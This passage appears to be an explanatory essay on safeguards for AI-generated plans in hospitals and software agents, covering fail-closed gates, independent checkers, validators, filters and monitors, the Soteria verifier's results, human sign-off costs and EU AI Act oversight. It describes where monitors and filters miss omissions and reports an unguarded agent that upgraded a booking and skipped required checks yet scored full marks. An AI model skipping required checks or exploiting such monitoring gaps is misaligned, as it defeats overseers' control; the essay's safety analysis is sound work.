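A fingerprint is a short code computed from the plan's full contents, so it changes if anyone edits the plan. The function `stop_safely` brings the system to a state where execution can halt without causing harm. Each rule has a drawback, and some need more than a line of code.

### When a check gives no answer

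A check can produce no result because data are missing, a program times out or nobody has run the test. The gate counts all of these cases as failures. In New York, the revised plan had no test result, and the machine treated the lack of an objection as approval.

ICRP describes a similar mistake with more serious consequences. In 2004, a French hospital changed how it shaped the radiation beam for prostate cancer. Its software for checking doses independently didn't work with the new technique, and measurements on patients would have been harder to interpret, so the hospital dropped both checks. Staff then selected the wrong option in the planning software. At least 23 patients received 20% to 35% more radiation than intended, and four died as a result. A rule against using plans that couldn't be checked would have required the hospital to adapt the checks before treating anyone.

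This rule makes the gate refuse some good plans. By contrast, the system described in *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), which carries out plans written in ordinary English, can finish a plan even when a step keeps failing its checks. It tests each step's output against a set of constraints and retries when a step fails. After a set number of failures, it accepts a language model's answer for that step. That may be reasonable for the scheduling and science problems used to test it, where a wrong answer hurts nobody, but in a hospital it would let a treatment continue after the software had found a fault.

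A gate can also ask a person instead of refusing. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe a robot planner called KnowNo that does this. A language model proposes several next actions and scores how likely each is to be right. KnowNo's developers set a threshold using example instructions with known answers, so that the correct action scores above it in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. If exactly one action scores above the threshold, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user.

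The 90% holds only if new instructions resemble the examples, and even then, some wrong actions can go ahead without a question. Raising it to 99% would lower the threshold, leave more actions to choose from and produce more questions.

### A checker with different blind spots

A check adds little if the checker makes the same mistakes as the planner. Samani and Atkeson discuss a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged its own plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A robot relying on this check would have run 92 plans, 41% of them invalid, compared with 45% without the check. In another version, feedback from a conventional validator helped GPT-4 increase its valid plans from 40 to 88 out of 100.

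Newer models may be better judges, but models that share training data or context can still make similar errors. For the same reason, the planner should not write the list of requirements for its own plan.

A hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, uses two very different methods to plan proton therapy for throat cancer, described in *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026). A neural network predicts the best dose for each point in the body. A separate tool estimates how low the dose to each organ can go, using simple regression on how much the organ overlaps the target. An error in the network is unlikely to recur in the regression, though errors in the organ outlines could affect both.

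The tool's estimates correlated with the final doses at 0.96 to 1.00, but staff had used the estimates as targets when they adjusted the plans, so the match is weaker evidence of the tool's accuracy. An independent second method also costs money to build and maintain.

### Where a plan can safely stop

The safest general rule is to run nothing until the whole plan has passed its checks. Otherwise, a plan may turn out to be incomplete only when a robot is halfway through it. The drawbacks are that execution has to wait, and that later steps sometimes depend on facts nobody can know at the start, such as what a search will return.

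A less strict rule is to run part of an incomplete plan only if that part ends in a state where it is safe to stop. Suppose a household robot has this plan for boiling water.

| Step | Safe to stop afterwards? |
|---|---|
| 1. Fill the pot | Yes |
| 2. Put the pot on the stove | Yes |
| 3. Switch on the stove | No |
| 4. Wait until the water boils | No |
| 5. Switch off the stove | Yes |

If the plan breaks off after step 4, the robot may carry out steps 1 and 2 while it asks for the rest. It must not start step 3, because no approved step would then return it to a safe state. In general, if the first *m* steps are approved, the robot may carry out the first *k*, where step *k* is the last of those *m* steps that leaves it in a safe state. Here *m* is 4 and *k* is 2.

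Someone has to decide which states are safe, and that can depend on how long they last. An open fridge is harmless for a minute but not overnight. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a care robot is halfway through lifting a patient out of bed. Before it starts lifting, the robot needs an approved way to finish the lift or lower the patient.

Executing only part of a plan can also cause problems even when it is physically safe. If a software agent books a flight and then finds no hotel, the traveller may have paid for a useless ticket. This is a reason to put steps that can't be undone as late as possible.

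### Irreversible steps and late changes

Irreversible steps need a check immediately before they run, because the facts may have changed since the plan was approved. A flight may have sold out, or a patient may have developed an allergy. The check should compare the exact action with the current facts and stop the action if anything is uncertain. Each check interrupts someone, and people who are also asked to approve trivial steps will soon approve everything, so designers should reserve the check for steps that are hard to undo.

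Any edit should cancel the plan's approval. The New York plan had passed its test before the first session, but the hospital was no longer using the tested version. A fingerprint would have let the machine detect the difference.

After a small change, rechecking only the edited part of a plan takes less work than repeating every check, but it could have missed the fault in New York. The planner had changed the beam intensities. The software saved these correctly but lost the leaf movements that should have followed from them.

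### Validators, filters and monitors

Samani and Atkeson distinguish three kinds of safeguard that don't depend on how reliable the language model is. A validator checks a plan before use. A filter changes an unsafe action just before it happens, without rejecting the rest of the plan. A monitor watches the execution and hands control to a fallback when danger is near. The table shows what each could do about a plan that never switches off the stove.

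| Safeguard | When it acts | Stove left on |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Before the plan runs | Rejects the plan, if the goal includes "stove off" |
| Filter | Just before each action | Probably does nothing, because each action is safe by itself |
| Monitor | During execution | Switches off the stove if the pot overheats |

A validator checks only the requirements that someone has written down, and a filter can block only the dangers that its model of the world predicts.

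A monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Take a delivery robot approaching a staircase at speed *v*. If it needs *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, it travels this far before it stops:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 2 metres per second squared, travels 1 metre before it starts braking and another 1 metre before it stops. A monitor that waits until the robot is 1 metre from the stairs will detect the danger correctly, but too late to prevent the fall.

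To catch an omission, monitoring software has to compare the execution with what the task requires as well as with the plan. AuntMinnie's *QA records shed light on radiotherapy patient errors* describes a hospital department that had an incident in which a machine's metal leaves wrongly moved to an open position. In 2008 the department wrote software to compare the leaves' planned movement with the movement in the machine's log. Such software can detect a machine that departs from its plan, but it might have missed the New York fault, because the saved plan had no leaf movements and the machine made none.

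### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies several of these rules to software agents. (This is a different He from the one in the errands study.) The researchers tested it on airline bookings, shop orders and computer tasks such as editing files. A language model turned each domain's written policy and tool descriptions into formal rules, which the researchers checked and completed by hand. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for the computer tasks.

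One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it. In symbols, simplified slightly:

∀ cancellation *c*, ∃ check *d*: *d* comes before *c*, *d* and *c* concern the same reservation, and *d* found no flights flown

Soteria's plans are flowcharts, because the right action often depends on what a tool returns. Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier called Dafny tries to prove three things about every path through the chart:

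- **Valid calls.** What the plan has established by that point guarantees the tool's preconditions.
- **Progress.** At every step, at least one branch is open. If a plan had one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old, it would get stuck at exactly 24.
- **Policy.** Every path obeys all the rules from start to finish.

In the researchers' example, a plan looks up a reservation, works out its age and cancels the reservation if it is no more than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects this plan because no path includes the check for flown flights. The language model receives the reason and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

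If Soteria still has no fully verified plan, it normally runs the best partly verified one and warns the agent which rules the plan has not been proven to follow. Because this departs from refusing by default, Soteria has a second safeguard. Before each call, a program adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks it if the combined sequence would break a rule. The agent can then look at the remaining steps of the plan for another way forward. The researchers call this program a monitor, but it is closer to a filter in Samani and Atkeson's terms.

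Blocking single calls can't ensure that a required later step happens. For example, one rule in the computer tasks is that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Proposing the write doesn't break the rule, and if the agent stops after writing, there is no call to block. Plan verification can catch this omission in advance, because every successful path has to include the reading step. Soteria also checks for unmet duties at the end of the task, but by then the file has already changed.

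For high-stakes work, Soteria has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and allows only the actions available at the current point in the plan. For example, if a customer who is cancelling one reservation asks about another, the agent may look up the second reservation in normal mode because that breaks no rule, but strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

### How well Soteria worked

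The researchers compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other safety systems on 207 tasks. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the best alternative and then Soteria.

| Language model | Airline | Shop | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 / 60 | 20 / 35 | 2 / 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 / 62 | 39 / 46 | 2 / 16 |
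| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 / 70 | 32 / 56 | 5 / 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 / 88 | 47 / 90 | 12 / 19 |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests, while every alternative broke some. But the researchers measured violations against the same rules that Soteria enforces, so a perfect score mostly confirms that the blocking worked. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, but an action that no written rule prohibited would still not count as a violation.

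Some of Soteria's leads are uncertain. In a repeat of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers ran each system five times and limited Soteria to three attempts to repair a plan. Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best alternative averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks to see which safeguard mattered most. Sub-plans are ready-made, verified plans for standard procedures such as cancellations.

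| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with blocking of calls | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying a plan offers little protection if the agent can then do something else. Verification made little difference until the system also blocked calls. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning rounds, so most of the remaining violations probably came from the agent departing from a good plan.

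Strict mode addresses this, but the experiments used the normal mode. Refusing every plan that wasn't fully verified would have blocked 3 of those 68 rounds, or about 4%. Without sub-plans, it would have blocked 22 of 60, or 37%.

In conversations, Soteria cost more than the alternatives because it made a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 using Soteria, compared with $0.32 using the unguarded agent. On the computer tasks, which needed one plan each, Soteria cost less, at $0.43 compared with $0.97 for the unguarded agent.

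Soteria's three proofs don't establish that a plan covers everything the user asked for, so one that cancels a reservation but omits the refund could pass all three. On the computer tasks, the unguarded Opus agent completed 13 of 43 and Soteria completed 8, but 8 of the unguarded agent's 13 completions involved a violation. Whether the rules are worth completing five fewer tasks depends on how harmful the violations would have been.

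A benchmark that looks only at the final result can reward an agent that skips required checks. One airline customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The unguarded agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without the required checks. It received full marks because both reservations were cancelled.

### What a human signature adds

Many requirements have no formal version, so a person has to decide whether to release the plan. To estimate the value of this sign-off, suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, 100 of them incomplete. A grader catches 70% of the incomplete plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the complete ones. The table also includes a second grader with the same rates, and either grader can veto a plan.

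| Sign-off | Incomplete plans released | Complete plans released | Share of released plans that are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One grader | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Two independent graders | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
| Two graders who both miss the same 20 | 20 | 812 | 2.4% |

The second grader catches 21 more incomplete plans if the two graders make independent mistakes, but only 10 if they mostly miss the same flaws. Either way, adding that grader requires 885 more readings and loses about 43 more good plans. At GDPval's estimate of $86 per review, each additional incomplete plan caught would cost about $3,600 in the first case and $7,600 in the second.

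A program may be a better second checker than another person. If it caught half of the 30 incomplete plans that the first grader missed and rejected no complete ones, 1.7% of the released plans would be incomplete. That rate is higher than with two independent graders but lower than with two similar ones, and the program would give graders no extra reading.

ICRP explains that if two people calculate a radiation dose separately and their results differ by less than 5%, a major error is very unlikely, because both would have had to make a mistake of the same size in the same direction. This check works only if neither person has seen the other's answer. ICRP also warns that even many double checks can fail if staff do them mechanically.

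Two graders could both make mistakes because they are tired. The hospital department that AuntMinnie describes found that treatment errors were more likely later in the day. If graders are also less alert then, a second grader signing off at the end of the same shift would catch less than the table suggests.

At the Groningen hospital, a planner spends about two hours adjusting each AI plan. A doctor, a planner and a physicist then examine it together, slice by slice. Van Bruggen and colleagues report that this group accepted all 78 plans over 28 months. The adjustments seem to have helped, since the share of plans with enough dose to the areas around the tumour rose from 78% to 88%. But because the group rejected nothing, we can't tell from the study what share of bad plans the group would catch.

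One way to measure that share is to occasionally queue deliberately incomplete plans, with a separate lock that prevents anyone from running them. Graders who know that test plans exist may also read more carefully.

### The harm from stopping

These rules can also do harm by stopping a good plan. A patient with a severe infection may not be able to wait an hour for a second signature, and a cancer can grow while a hospital revises a plan that was already good enough.

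In the Groningen study, the plans for 10 of the 78 patients delivered enough radiation to only 97.5% to 97.9% of the treated area, just short of the 98% target. The doctors used the plans anyway. A hard stop at 98% would have blocked treatment for these patients, 13% of the total, until someone made a better plan, which takes a day or two by hand. Some of them might have benefited from a better plan, but a program that checks only the threshold can't weigh that benefit against the delay.

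Blocking can also leave a software agent stuck. In Soteria's tests on shop orders, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 53.5% of tasks, including those with violations. With the three other safety systems, which block calls but provide no verified plan, it completed between 35% and 45%. But on the airline tasks, one of those systems raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate from 48% to 60%.

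Frequent false alarms may also lead people to approve plans without reading them, especially since the errands study found that plausible plans win trust easily. If only 10 of 1,000 plans are incomplete, the grader in the earlier example makes seven correct rejections and about 50 wrong ones. Suppose routine approval cuts the share of incomplete plans caught from 70% to 30%, and the share of complete plans wrongly rejected from 5% to 1%. In the original example, with 100 incomplete plans, 7.3% of released plans would then be incomplete, which isn't much better than the 10% with no grader.

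The best reply to these objections is to match the gate to the harm at stake. Samani and Atkeson recommend checking when the expected cost of acting without a check is higher than the cost of the check, including its errors. For a single plan, a check is worthwhile if:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *K* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the plan is incomplete, *c* is the share of incomplete plans the check catches, and *H* is the harm from running an incomplete plan. *K* is the cost of the check, including any harm from waiting for it, *f* is the share of complete plans it wrongly rejects, and *D* is the harm from delaying a complete plan.

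For the grader in the first example, this becomes 0.07 × *H* > *K* + 0.045 × *D*. At $86 per review, and with no harm from delay, the check is worth doing if an incomplete plan would cause more than about $1,230 of damage. Most medical treatment therefore justifies a human check, but fetching milk does not. In an emergency, *K* can be so high that even a good check does more harm than it prevents.

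Designers can reduce the harm from blocking a plan by preparing a fallback. In New York, the patient already had a tested plan that had worked for four sessions. It gave some organs more radiation than the doctor wanted, but using it for another day while staff checked the revision would have been far safer than running an untested plan. Where no tested plan exists, the gate can send urgent cases straight to a person with the authority to override it, and record the reason for any override.

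A hospital that relaxes its checks after a run of good plans should still examine a random sample. Otherwise, as Samani and Atkeson point out, it won't notice if the planner gets worse. In Groningen, staff made a full manual plan for every fifth patient for comparison, and the researchers suggest every tenth might be enough as confidence grows.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also matches safeguards to risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting.

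The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each plan before it runs. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some policing and border control uses are exempt.

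These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Software that plans medical treatment will often belong to the second group, because it can count as a medical device.
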